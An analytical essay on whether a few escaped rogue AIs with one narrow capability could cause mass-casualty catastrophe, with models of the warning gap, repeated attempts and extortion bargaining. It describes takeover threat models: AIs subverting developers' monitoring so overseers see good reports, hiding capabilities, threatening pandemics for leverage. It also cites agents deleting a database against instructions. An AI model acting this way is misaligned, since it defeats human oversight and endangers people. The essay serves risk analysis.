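# Whether a small population of rogue AIs could cause catastrophe through one narrow capability

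## The question and the terms needed to state it

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of any person or organisation, whatever its goal. Most writing on the subject concerns machines far more intelligent than any human. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio treats loss of control over powerful AI as an important case of existential risk, and notes that AI scientists disagree profoundly about the potential for such a loss.

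The question concerns a much weaker system. Suppose some copies of an AI are running on machines that nobody can find or switch off. They are no better than humans at most things, though they may be very good at one or two. Could they still kill millions of people?

Narrow leverage means the power to do very large harm through one or a few abilities, without general superiority over humans. An AI with enough of it would have what the AI-risk researcher Kaj Sotala calls a major strategic advantage, which is enough to endanger human society but not to dominate it. In many accounts of AI risk, an escaped AI must gather money, computers and helpers, and perhaps improve its own design, before it can overpower anyone, which gives people time to respond. An AI might be able to skip this build-up if a single ability gave it enough power.

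### Uncontainable, catastrophic, disempowering

The phrase "loss of control" covers at least three conditions that can occur separately. An AI is *uncontainable* if it keeps running and acting despite determined efforts by its developer and governments to stop it. It is *able to cause catastrophe* if it can do serious harm on a global scale, meaning ten million or more deaths (this is Sotala's threshold, and other writers use different ones). It is *able to disempower humanity* if it can lastingly take away our ability to decide our own future.

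Published definitions of loss of control often don't separate it from the harm it might cause. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a playbook on loss of control from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the definitions in use. Experts who met in Shanghai in 2025 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety described systems operating outside anyone's control and "posing catastrophic and existential risks", which implies that losing control always brings those risks. The definition in the International AI Safety Report requires only that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, so an AI could meet that definition without hurting anyone.

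A crisis exercise from the US research organisation RAND gives a fictional example of an AI that is uncontainable but has not caused a catastrophe. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, in which players act as the US president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that the attack was carried out by autonomous AI agents that have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. The worldwide spread was scripted, so the exercise is little evidence of whether a real AI could achieve it. It does show that the two conditions are separable, since nobody can stop these agents and the stated death toll is 26.

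METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the best guide to how close real systems were to being uncontainable in early 2026. METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether agents inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. Such deployments would fall well short of surviving an effort by governments to find them and shut them down. METR also expected robustness to rise substantially within months, and its assessment period ended before the agent incidents of summer 2026. The companies could redact information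 and leave the exercise without any announcement, which METR acknowledges as a weakness.

An AI that could start a pandemic but do nothing else of note could cause a catastrophe without being able to disempower anyone. COVID-19 killed more than ten million people by the usual estimates of excess deaths, and humans kept control of their own affairs throughout. Such an AI could kill on the same scale but would have no way to govern the survivors, or even to make them keep its servers running.

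Disempowerment, in turn, need not mean extinction. An AI that controlled the weapons and the power stations could leave every human alive and make all the major decisions itself. It might gain that control without causing ten million deaths, so these conditions need not be met in order. The first two can also be reversed. A system in a company's own data centre might start a disaster before staff switch it off, even if they can do so and act within the hour.

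### The gap, and what people could do with it

The gap is the time between the first uncontainable AI and the first AI able to cause catastrophe. If the gap lasts for years, governments could treat a visible escape as an early warning and use the time to restrict the training of stronger systems, protect power and water networks, and hunt for the escaped copies. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends measures that would help, including containment methods that developers can apply rapidly, international coordination, and better security for model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained AI, which anyone with enough computing power can run).

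People in AI safety call such a visible escape a warning shot. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines the term as a public display of misalignment that stops short of existential harm. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Early on, people in the field often assumed that no such display would precede disaster. According to the essay, that assumption looks weaker now, partly because AI abilities have turned out to be jagged, strong in some areas and poor in others.

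Jagged capabilities can give people more warning of a rogue AI or less. An AI that is mediocre at most things may fail publicly when it tries to escape, which would warn people. But the same AI could also have one ability strong enough to kill millions, which would shorten the time between warning and catastrophe. If that time shrank to nothing, the catastrophe itself would be the first unmistakable sign of a rogue AI. A policy of waiting for clear evidence before acting therefore relies on narrow leverage being hard to get.

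Even a long gap is useful only if people know they are in it. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually. Stix and colleagues point out that this would make it hard to identify when control is lost, especially in advance.

In the first turn of the RAND exercise, the players did not know whether China or a rogue AI had attacked, and the two possibilities called for incompatible responses. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China would therefore antagonise the partner it most needed. Players also doubted that the United States could coordinate a shutdown of its vulnerable systems, or that anyone had written a plan for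 one. This evidence is thin, because Smith and colleagues ran the scenario only four times, with about fifty players in all, most of them analysts rather than current or former officials. Still, *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligence, reaches a similar view by argument alone. It argues that it is hard to predict whether warning shots will come, and that humanity is unprepared to take full advantage of them.

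### Degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues have tried to map the outcomes between a misbehaving chatbot and human extinction. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of these scenarios described an outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost.

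They placed those 12 on two axes. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by keeping the AI from doing further damage and by halting the harmful process it has already started. Persistence does not include how hard it is to repair the damage afterwards.

Economic loss stands in for both. Each axis runs from 0 to 100, and a scenario's position is

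100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

so that a loss of one dollar sits at 0 and a loss of $550 trillion at 100. Because the scale is logarithmic, a loss of $1.4 billion already comes out at 62.

That figure marks the first boundary. In 2011, the US Department of Homeland Security decided that a cyberattack on data would count as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion, which is roughly $1.4 billion after inflation. Harm below this boundary is called *Deviation*, and people can contain it easily and cheaply. The playbook's examples are a coding AI that wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought a product when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest one.

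*Bounded* loss of control is above the line and covers great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario, an AI locks human administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline despite the AI's resistance, and recovery is slow. *Strict* loss of control, the highest category, is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the standard example. Eight of the 12 scenarios are Bounded and four are Strict.

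A limited but destructive rogue AI belongs in the Bounded category. Dividing $550 trillion evenly among about eight billion people gives roughly $69,000 per person. At that value, ten million deaths would come to about $690 billion, or 80 on the scale, which is close to midway between the two boundaries. This score is only a rough estimate, since a higher value per life would raise it. The category is broad enough to include both a costly cyber incident that kills no one and the deaths of ten million people.

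Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so all 12 scenarios on their map lie on one diagonal line. They regard the two as nearly equivalent for these cases and invite others to refine the method. This is a significant flaw for studying narrow leverage, because the cases of most interest lie off the diagonal. An AI that nobody can remove, but that only earns money to rent servers, is extremely persistent and barely severe. An AI that starts an epidemic and goes offline the same day scores zero on the first component of persistence and high on the second. A single economic figure can't show these differences. The playbook also leaves disempowerment out of scope because its nature is uncertain, so an AI that ruled over humans without killing them has no clear place on the map.

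Other scales have a related problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's description of Level 5 combines ineffective corrective measures with harm at scale, so an AI that was uncontainable but harmless would meet half of it.

### Four routes

The eight Bounded scenarios include two engineered pandemics, two disruptions of critical infrastructure, one large war and one case of human manipulation. (The remaining two are a cybersecurity incident and an economic disruption.) These correspond closely to the four routes by which a limited rogue AI might reach ten million deaths:

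- It could bring about the release of a biological weapon that spreads from person to person without further help.
- It could attack the computers that run power, water or fuel supplies, and keep them down long enough for people to die of the shortage.
- It could interfere with the information or the communications on which leaders rely in a nuclear crisis, so that states do the killing.
- It could persuade, pay or deceive people into acting for it, either as a route in itself or as a way to obtain the hands that the other routes require.

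### Rogue action and misuse

In all of these the AI acts for itself, whereas in misuse a person with a harmful aim uses an AI to achieve it. Rogue action does not require malice on the AI's part. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies risks by who acts, with what intent and with what competence. In its case of sudden loss of control, the AI's intent can vary, but the AI must be competent enough to make and carry out plans that end in catastrophe. The paper's example is a superintelligence that creates bioweapons and builds drones. This doesn't show whether a narrow rogue AI could cause catastrophe, because a superintelligence has the general superiority that a narrow AI lacks.

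A human attacker already has a body, a legal identity and perhaps a laboratory job. A rogue AI has to acquire substitutes for these, and someone could notice each attempt. The AI also has advantages, however. A company can refuse a user's request or close the account, but neither step would stop a copy running on hardware that the company does not control. Deterrence is also weaker, because it is unclear what a government could threaten a rogue AI with. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) observes that traditional defence planning is about human adversaries, whether states or smaller groups, and that a self-directed AI could combine human-level thinking with the speed and reach of software.

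Yet much of the evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from the study of misuse, and surveys of the field reflect this in their structure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) places biological and cyber risk under misuse, in a different chapter from misalignment. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 likewise lists loss of control under malfunctions, separately from misuse.

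The most likely explanation is practical. Researchers can recruit two groups of people, give one group an AI, and measure how much better that group does at a task, which is called uplift. No comparable experiment exists for a rogue AI, because creating one to study it would be reckless. Misuse is also the more immediate problem for companies and governments, since people who want to do harm already exist.

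How far this evidence applies to rogue AIs depends on what the human participants contributed. If novices with an AI's help fail at hands-on laboratory work, then an AI directing a recruited novice faces much the same obstacle. An expert's success with an AI's help is weaker evidence of what a rogue AI could do, because the skill may have been the expert's. A study may also understate the danger, because participants usually have limited hours and one assistant, often with safeguards switched on, while a rogue AI could run many copies for months without safeguards.

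## The theoretical case that one strong ability could be enough

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity's position beside a far more intelligent machine to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Humans got that power by being better than gorillas at almost everything that matters for controlling territory, including planning, cooperating and making tools, rather than through any one skill.

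Bostrom calls the power such a machine would have a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale proposes a more testable definition. An actor has this advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to advance, and would plausibly be willing to do so. The closest historical parallel in the post is the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several American hawks wanted a preventive war, but President Eisenhower balked at the expected death toll.

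Some critics doubt that intelligence would bring this much power. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to one chapter of the book, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to a human as a human does to a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant compared to a mouse. Elephants have far larger brains than mice but do not run the world. The criticisms pimpale collects are more practical. A new weapon may need slow physical experiments and may not work in the field, and the victim may still be able to retaliate. If AI systems improve over months or years instead of days, several projects may stay too close together for any one of them to dominate.

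Only some of this applies to narrow leverage. Slow physical experiments would delay a biological weapon as much as any other weapon. But while retaliation can stop an attacker from ruling, it can't undo the deaths the attack has already caused. Close competition between projects could even increase the risk, since more systems would be able to cause a catastrophe, though none could dominate the others.

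### Catastrophe without domination

Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* makes the central objection to using domination as the standard, which is that an AI can cause a catastrophe without achieving it. An AI that attacked human civilisation, destroyed much of humanity, and perished in the process would not have had a decisive strategic advantage by Bostrom's definition, because it never dominated anything.

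Sotala therefore defines a *major strategic advantage* as a level of advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". In his summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, he gives the example of an AI that acts too early and fails to take over, but kills hundreds of millions of people. He adds that a catastrophe could weaken institutions and make coordination harder, which might help another out-of-control AI do more damage later.

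The choice of definition affects which dangers an analysis can find. In the chapter's Polish translation, *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), Sotala builds on a fault tree that Barrett and Baum published in 2017. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a disaster and works down through the conditions that would produce it. In theirs, catastrophe follows if an AI becomes superintelligent and gains a decisive strategic advantage, and if its actions are unsafe. Each of these two conditions has three more beneath it. The model deliberately covers only superintelligence, so it leaves out an AI that kills ten million people without gaining such an advantage.

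Sotala sees some sense in concentrating on world domination, since people who could deal with an AI capable of taking over the world could most likely deal with a weaker one. But he worries that readers who find domination far-fetched will dismiss the rest of the analysis too. He also notes that some defences might prevent a decisive advantage without preventing a major one. For example, a government that kept its armed forces off every network would make a takeover much harder, but this would not help stop an epidemic.

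So what would an AI need, if not superiority at everything? Sotala asks readers to imagine an AI that has the abilities necessary for a world takeover and no others. It would not count as superintelligent in the usual sense, and it would be just as dangerous. He calls such abilities *crucial capabilities* and concentrates on three:

- biological warfare, meaning the development and release of plagues;
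- cyberwarfare, meaning attacks on critical infrastructure;
- social manipulation, meaning persuading enough people to do what the AI wants. One person could be enough if that person were a head of state.

He does not claim that the list is complete. It does not include interference in a nuclear crisis as a separate item, although an AI would probably need cyberwarfare or manipulation to attempt it. He does use nuclear weapons to show that enormous destruction doesn't require superhuman intelligence, since whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human abilities.

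Sotala extends this to the Soviet biological weapons programme, and concludes that humans are able to cause such disasters but the values of the people in key positions have prevented them. He is right that such disasters don't require superhuman intelligence, but his argument is less convincing about resources. Both of his examples are state programmes that had large workforces and took years of industrial effort. They show that organised humans can build the means to kill millions, but a few escaped AIs would have to build those means themselves or get them from someone who already had them.

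### Why the danger threshold depends on defences

In Sotala's account, an AI becomes a catastrophic risk when its offensive ability in some crucial domain is enough to overcome the existing defences. The dangerous level of skill therefore varies with those defences. The biological ability needed to threaten millions of people depends on how quickly the world detects and contains outbreaks, and the cyber ability needed depends on how well utilities protect their systems and how fast they can restore them.

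As an invented example, suppose that attack and defence can be measured on a common scale, and that an AI's cyber ability starts at 40 and rises by 6 points a month, while defences start at 100. If the defences don't improve, the AI catches up in month 10. If they improve by 2 points a month, it catches up in month 15. If they improve by 6 points a month or more, it never does. Real abilities don't sit on a single scale like this, but the example shows why testing the AI alone cannot settle whether it is dangerous.

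Decisive advantages are relative in the same way. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler may also have to be safe from existing and future attacks.

Defences can also change in response to an attack. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant worries about an AI that can only trade shares, but does it well enough to end up owning much of the world's wealth. Another replies that people would shut down the stock markets first and go back to trading in person on paper. This is plausible because the trader's power depends on an institution that people can close. A shutdown would be a much less plausible defence for an electricity grid, because a country cannot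 switch its grid off for long without causing the deaths it is trying to prevent.

A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) applies a similar idea to policy. It discusses *tripwires*, which are abilities that would commit a developer to put specified protections in place. For an ability to be a good tripwire, there must be a plausible account of how it could cause harm, and the potential damage must be very high. The risk should also be hard to reduce, because a commitment isn't clearly needed when protections are easy to put in place.

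The threshold also depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. The Carnegie paper covers threats that could do more than $100 billion of damage. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a study in which experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI with dangerous capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or had intangible effects on civilisation, so a cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion but killed no one would count. The 21.5% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that an AI kills ten million people, with or without a human directing it.

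### The gap as a formula

The gap ends when an AI first becomes able to cause catastrophe. If there are several ways to get there, the earliest one sets that date:

gap = min(B, C, N, P, S) − U

Here B, C, N and P are the dates when biology, cyberattack, nuclear interference and manipulating people would each be enough for a catastrophe. S is the date when an AI is broadly superior to humans, and U is the date when an AI first becomes uncontainable. "Min" means the earliest date in the brackets.

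Suppose the first uncontainable AI appears at month 0. Cyber ability becomes enough to cause a catastrophe at month 10, biological ability becomes enough at month 15, broad superiority arrives at month 24, and the other two routes open later still. There would then be 10 months to respond before the first route opens. Someone who considered only broad superiority would expect to have 24 months.

Suppose that governments use the warning to harden their infrastructure and push the cyber date back from month 10 to month 20. This gains them five months, not ten, because the biology date, month 15, now comes first. To gain more, they would have to improve biological defences as well. Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, argues more generally that blocking one pathway is not enough when any of several would suffice. The Center on Long-Term Risk's overview of how people might misuse very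 advanced AI similarly finds that no single strategy is sufficient. It adds that measures against different risks can conflict, as when guarding against terrorists makes it harder to limit surveillance.

Uncertainty about the dates shortens the expected gap further. Suppose the cyber date is equally likely to be month 5 or month 15, and the biology date is independently equally likely to be month 10 or month 20. The averages are still 10 and 15, but the four equally likely combinations put the earlier date at month 5, 5, 10 or 15, for an average of 8.75. A planner who estimates each route separately and then takes the earliest average will be too optimistic, and adding more uncertain routes can make the error larger.

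The gap need not be positive. Sotala holds that crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere on the path from narrow AI to superintelligence, which includes the time before any AI can resist being shut down. If cyber ability in the example were enough at month −3, the gap would be minus three months. For those three months, an AI able to cause a catastrophe would exist, but its developer could still switch it off. When an uncontainable AI then appeared, it might be able to do enormous harm immediately, so its escape would give no useful warning.

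During those three months the danger would depend on how long an attack takes. For each pathway to domination, pimpale considers the "breakout time", meaning how long an actor would need to control the AI. A negative gap is most worrying for harms that continue without the attacker. A contagious disease keeps spreading after the AI that caused its release has gone offline, but an attack on a power grid has to keep the power off for a long time while engineers try to restore it. An AI that people can find and stop within a week might therefore succeed with a disease but fail against a power grid.

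The dates may describe different systems. A specialised biology program could be powerful enough to matter without being able to act on its own, while an AI that can survive on rented servers could be poor at biology. Unless a human misuses the program, the danger begins only when one AI has both the ability and the independence, or when an independent AI gains access to the specialised tool. B and C in the formula should therefore be the dates for a system that could plausibly go rogue.

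Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, once put two different conditions in one safety level, ASL-4. According to Anthropic's description, quoted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the level covered models that could replicate, gather resources and indefinitely avoid being shut down. It also covered situations in which AI had become the main source of national security risk in a major area. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the time that ASL-4 might arrive anywhere from 2025 to 2028. Grouping the two conditions made sense if both called for similar precautions, but a single forecast for the level doesn't show which would come first or how long the other would take to follow.

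### Chains of steps and repeated attempts

Each route described so far is a chain of steps that must all succeed. The AI might have to stay hidden while it prepares, obtain what it needs, and carry out the attack on a scale that defenders fail to contain. Sotala acknowledges that critics object to AI-risk arguments for this reason. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* finds a notable lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI could go from its current abilities to threatening humanity.

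A scenario that requires several steps can be unlikely overall even if each step sounds likely. For example, if there are four independent steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is 6.25% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

Sotala answers that there are several routes, and any one of them would be enough. Four independent routes with a 6.25% chance each would give about a 23% chance that at least one succeeds. This is a fair reply to someone who attacks a single scenario and concludes that the danger is gone, but each route still requires just as many steps. The routes are also not really independent, since they share steps such as staying hidden and obtaining resources, and an AI that fails at those would fail on every route.

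An AI that survives its failures might do much better, because it could try again. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and let q be the chance that a failed attempt gets the AI stopped for good. The AI succeeds on the first attempt with probability p. Otherwise it fails but survives with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and is back where it started. If s is the chance that it eventually succeeds, then

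s = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)s

and solving for s gives

s = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q))

With p at 6.25%, the chance of eventual success is about 6% if every failure is final (q = 1), about 12% if half are, and 40% if one in ten is. The AI is more likely than not to succeed once q falls below 1 in 15.

So being uncontainable increases the danger, possibly by a lot, even if it adds nothing to the AI's skill at biology or hacking. An uncontainable AI is by definition hard to stop, so q is low and the AI is likely to survive its mistakes. For the agents that METR assessed in early 2026, which could not have survived a determined government search, q would have been close to 1 after any attempt that people noticed.

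However, the retries take time. At q = 0.1, the AI makes an average of 6.4 attempts before it succeeds or people stop it. If each attempt took six months, the attempts would take more than three years on average, and defenders would have learned a great deal by then.

The formula treats the attempts as independent and the defences as static, so the tenth attempt is as likely to work as the first. Changing these assumptions can change the answer a lot. The table compares the basic calculation with two variations. In one, the AI can repeat just the step that failed instead of starting over, though each failed step carries the risk q. In the other, the AI starts over after each failure, and defenders learn enough from the failure to halve the AI's chance of success on the next attempt.

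| Chance that a failure is final (q) | Start over each time | Repeat only the failed step | Start over, with p halved after each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 20% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 68% | 11% |

The bottom row ranges from 11% to 68%, even though the AI's initial skill is the same throughout. What defenders learn from a failed attempt seems to matter about as much as whether they can catch the AI. But they can learn only from failures they notice, and an AI that fails to buy something or break into a network may leave no sign of a larger plan.

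Assuming independence can mislead in other ways. Suppose there is an even chance that the route is impossible, and that otherwise each attempt has a 12.5% chance of working. The average chance on the first attempt is still 6.25%, but at q = 0.1 the chance of eventual success is 29% instead of 40%, because repeated attempts don't help if the route is impossible. The steps within an attempt can also be related. If the 50% at every step reflects the same doubt about whether the AI is competent at all, a competent AI might pass all four steps and an incompetent one none, so the chance of completing the whole chain could be close to 50% instead of 6.25%.

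A population of AIs could have a similar effect to repeated attempts by one. In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many escaped systems attack despite poor odds because each expects a more capable rival to act first if it waits. If ten independent AIs each had only one attempt, with a 6.25% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 48%. The chance would be much lower for ten copies of the same model, since they would tend to make the same mistakes.

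### Would an AI good at one route be good at everything?

The case for narrow leverage also faces the objection that planning an attack, hiding it, obtaining money and dealing with unexpected problems all take general competence. An AI that could do all this well enough to kill millions might be better than humans at almost everything else too. In that case B, C, N and P would be no earlier than S, and the gap in the example would be 24 months after all.

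This is partly right. An AI with outstanding knowledge of biology but no ability to plan would be a tool that needed a person to direct it. To take any of these routes, a rogue AI would have to be reasonably capable across a range of tasks. "Narrow" describes the source of its power, so the AI could still be a generalist.

But reasonable competence is much less than superiority. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control: intelligence amplification, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI could fall short of this in all six areas and still find one weak point in the defences.

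An AI could have only one route to catastrophe even if it were equally good at everything. Suppose it scores 60 on every ability, and that causing a catastrophe takes a score of 50 by cyberattack and 70 by biology, while broad superiority takes 100. Cyberattack is the only route open to this AI, even though it has no special talent for hacking. The objection assumes that an AI's abilities rise together, but even if they do, the thresholds can differ.

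An AI's abilities also don't have to be equally strong. Bostrom himself expects that AIs might have very different skill profiles. Sotala uses this point against a popular criticism of the whole field, that superintelligence makes no sense because intelligence is not a single quantity. If intelligence is many separate skills, an AI can be dangerous by excelling only at the ones that matter for causing harm. A sceptic can't consistently argue both that intelligence is many separate skills and that skill in one area brings skill in all the others. Only tests can show how uneven real systems are in biology and hacking.

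A better version of the objection is that a narrow strength might not stay narrow. *Superintelligence 8* gives the example of an AI that is good at AI research and uses this to build social skills. Sotala makes a similar point about crucial capabilities. An AI skilled at manipulation could find human collaborators with the abilities it lacks, and one skilled at hacking could find compromising information to blackmail people with. If this happened quickly, an AI would spend little time strong in one area and ordinary in the rest. But even if the AI in the example used its early strength to reach broad superiority at month 12 instead of month 24, the cyber route would still open at month 10.

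## Whether an AI that can destroy could also compel

An AI that could kill millions of people might get more by threatening to do it than by doing it. A few copies on rented servers have no factories, soldiers or legal standing. A believable threat could make people supply some of these, or at least leave the servers running, so one narrow capability might bring the AI some broader power.

### Shulman's account of a takeover

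The researcher Carl Shulman described how this might happen in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his scenario, the AIs first use hacking to take over the servers they run on, including the software their developers use to monitor and retrain them. The developers keep receiving good reports while the AIs do as they like. The AIs don't have to escape, and they have some reason to stay, since people keep supplying them with chips and electricity.

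At this stage the AIs still have little physical power, and someone could destroy their servers. Shulman therefore expects them to favour methods that take a lot of knowledge and little equipment, such as stealing money. North Korea already does this, with cyber abilities he considers puny next to those of the United States or China. He says tens of billions of dollars wouldn't build a nation-scale military but would pay people to do things, including criminals who don't know whom they are working for.

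Biological weapons are the other main example. Shulman thinks they depend less on industrial infrastructure than any other weapon of mass destruction, since they don't require anything like centrifuges or uranium mines. He says little about the laboratory work that turns a design into a weapon, but this omission matters less in his scenario than it would for an AI that had no laboratory.

Shulman says an AI with a weapon that could kill most humans would be "playing at the level of the superpowers". The threat might deter a government that planned to destroy the server farms. Patel objects that leaders should choose to lose most of their population rather than lose everything to an AI whose real aim is to take over. Shulman replies that they would be choosing between certain death now and a chance of surviving, and that the AI's promises might even be true. He accepts that this threat isn't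 enough for the AI to take over everything, but thinks it could hold off many countermeasures.

He also describes a more selective threat, in which the AI develops a countermeasure to a disease before releasing it, so that it can spare those who surrender. The AI could also threaten individual leaders with assassination.

Shulman's main scenario assumes that many very capable AIs all want to take over and can coordinate, so none of them reports the others. On the day of the interview, he put the chance of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five. That estimate doesn't apply to a few escaped AIs with one outstanding ability, because they couldn't take several of the steps in his scenario.

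| Step | What it relies on | Could a limited rogue AI do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control the developer's servers unnoticed | AIs that should police each other all cooperate | Probably not, since other AIs would still be watching |
| Steal money and hire people | Hacking or fraud, and contact over the internet | Yes, on a smaller scale |
| Make a biological weapon | Extreme scientific skill, and people or machines to do the laboratory work | Only if biology is its strong ability and it can get the work done |
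| Threaten mass death | A weapon or a convincing bluff | Possibly |
| Spare those who surrender | A countermeasure as well, and the means to produce and distribute it | Much less likely |
| Trade advanced technology for protection | Knowledge well ahead of what states have | It would have little to sell |
| Rebuild industry after a war | Compact factories that can reproduce themselves | No |

### What a threat has to achieve

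In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard model from the study of war. Two sides, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, but the war destroys a fraction d of it. A therefore expects p(1 − d) from fighting and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). If p is 50% and d is 20%, each side expects 0.4, and any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war.

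Under the same formulas, an AI that would almost certainly lose a war could still have leverage because of the damage it can do. Suppose its chance of winning is only 5%, and war would again destroy 20% of what is in dispute. Humans would expect to get 0.76 of the original value by fighting (0.95 × 0.8), so they would do better to give the AI almost a quarter of it than to fight.

Aydin Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. If one side can make that outcome worse for the other, both may accept an extortionate agreement that leaves the weaker side worse off than if they had never met.

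Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power, because he thinks much weaker ones would pose little risk. An AI with one catastrophic weapon doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it is weak by most measures but a war with it could be as destructive as a war with a strong state.

To use that weapon for extortion, the AI has to prove that it has the weapon and convince people that it would use it. It also has to survive any attempt to stop it, make a demand that people can meet, and offer a promise in return that they can trust.

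Suppose a rogue AI tells a government that it will start an epidemic that kills 50 million people if anyone touches its servers. The government thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI has such a weapon. If it does, there is a 50% chance that it would try to use the weapon if raided, and a 40% chance that the raid would stop it in time. The expected toll of a raid is then 3 million deaths (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 50 million).

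Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI with the weapon would use it even if the government complied, which adds 1 million expected deaths. Complying also gives the AI time to grow and encourages imitators, and the government considers these two effects together as bad as 5 million deaths, whether or not the weapon exists. Complying is therefore as bad as 6 million deaths and refusing is as bad as 3 million, so the government raids the servers.

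| Situation | Cost of refusing (millions of deaths) | Cost of complying (millions of deaths or equivalent) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI has proved nothing | 3 | 6 | Refuse |
| The AI proves that it has the weapon | 15 | 10 | Comply |
| It has proof, but there is only a 10% chance that it would respond to a raid with the weapon | 3 | 10 | Refuse |
| It has proof, but a raid has a 90% chance of stopping it in time | 2.5 | 10 | Refuse |
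| It has proof, but there is a 30% chance that it would attack even if the government complied | 15 | 20 | Refuse |

The threat works in only one of the five cases, but a failed threat could still end in catastrophe. In the last case, the government is right to refuse even though it can still expect 15 million deaths.

### Proof, belief and trust

A state can prove that it has nuclear weapons by testing one, and it still has the rest afterwards. An AI that threatens to release a contagious pathogen has no equally safe way to prove that it can, because a test release might start the epidemic. If it shows experts the design instead, they can begin work on a vaccine. A cyberattack is easier to demonstrate on a small scale, but the demonstration would alert engineers that they have a vulnerability to fix.

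Without a demonstration, people would have to guess. Goldstein argues that they might guess badly because benchmark scores don't translate into a chance of winning a conflict, there have been no wars between AIs and humans to learn from, and both sides have an incentive to bluff. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that bargaining failures of this kind come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more capable AI may not solve them by default.

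In principle, an AI could compel people even if it lacked the ability to kill them, because it could bluff about having a weapon. But hoaxers could make the same threat, and a government that received many such threats would have reason to ignore the ones that came without proof.

Making a threat also reveals the AI. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, capable AIs benefit from hiding their ability, even if they are aligned with human interests. An AI that proves it can kill millions gives up this protection. Shulman notes that large server farms are easy to identify, and very large models need many chips. The interview's hypothetical 80-terabyte model would need 500 to 1,000 chips, each with 80 to 160 gigabytes of memory, just to hold it. Developers can transfer many, but not all, of a model's abilities to a smaller one. Shulman expects AIs to be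 most vulnerable in the earliest phases, so he would expect a takeover to begin in secret.

An AI that threatens to attack if raided may gain nothing by attacking after the raid, so others may doubt its threat. Shulman suspects that fear of mutual destruction would restrain rogue AIs less than it restrains states. Training constantly creates and ends individual copies, so the goals that survive training may attach little value to any one copy's survival. This is speculative, but if he is right, such threats would be more believable.

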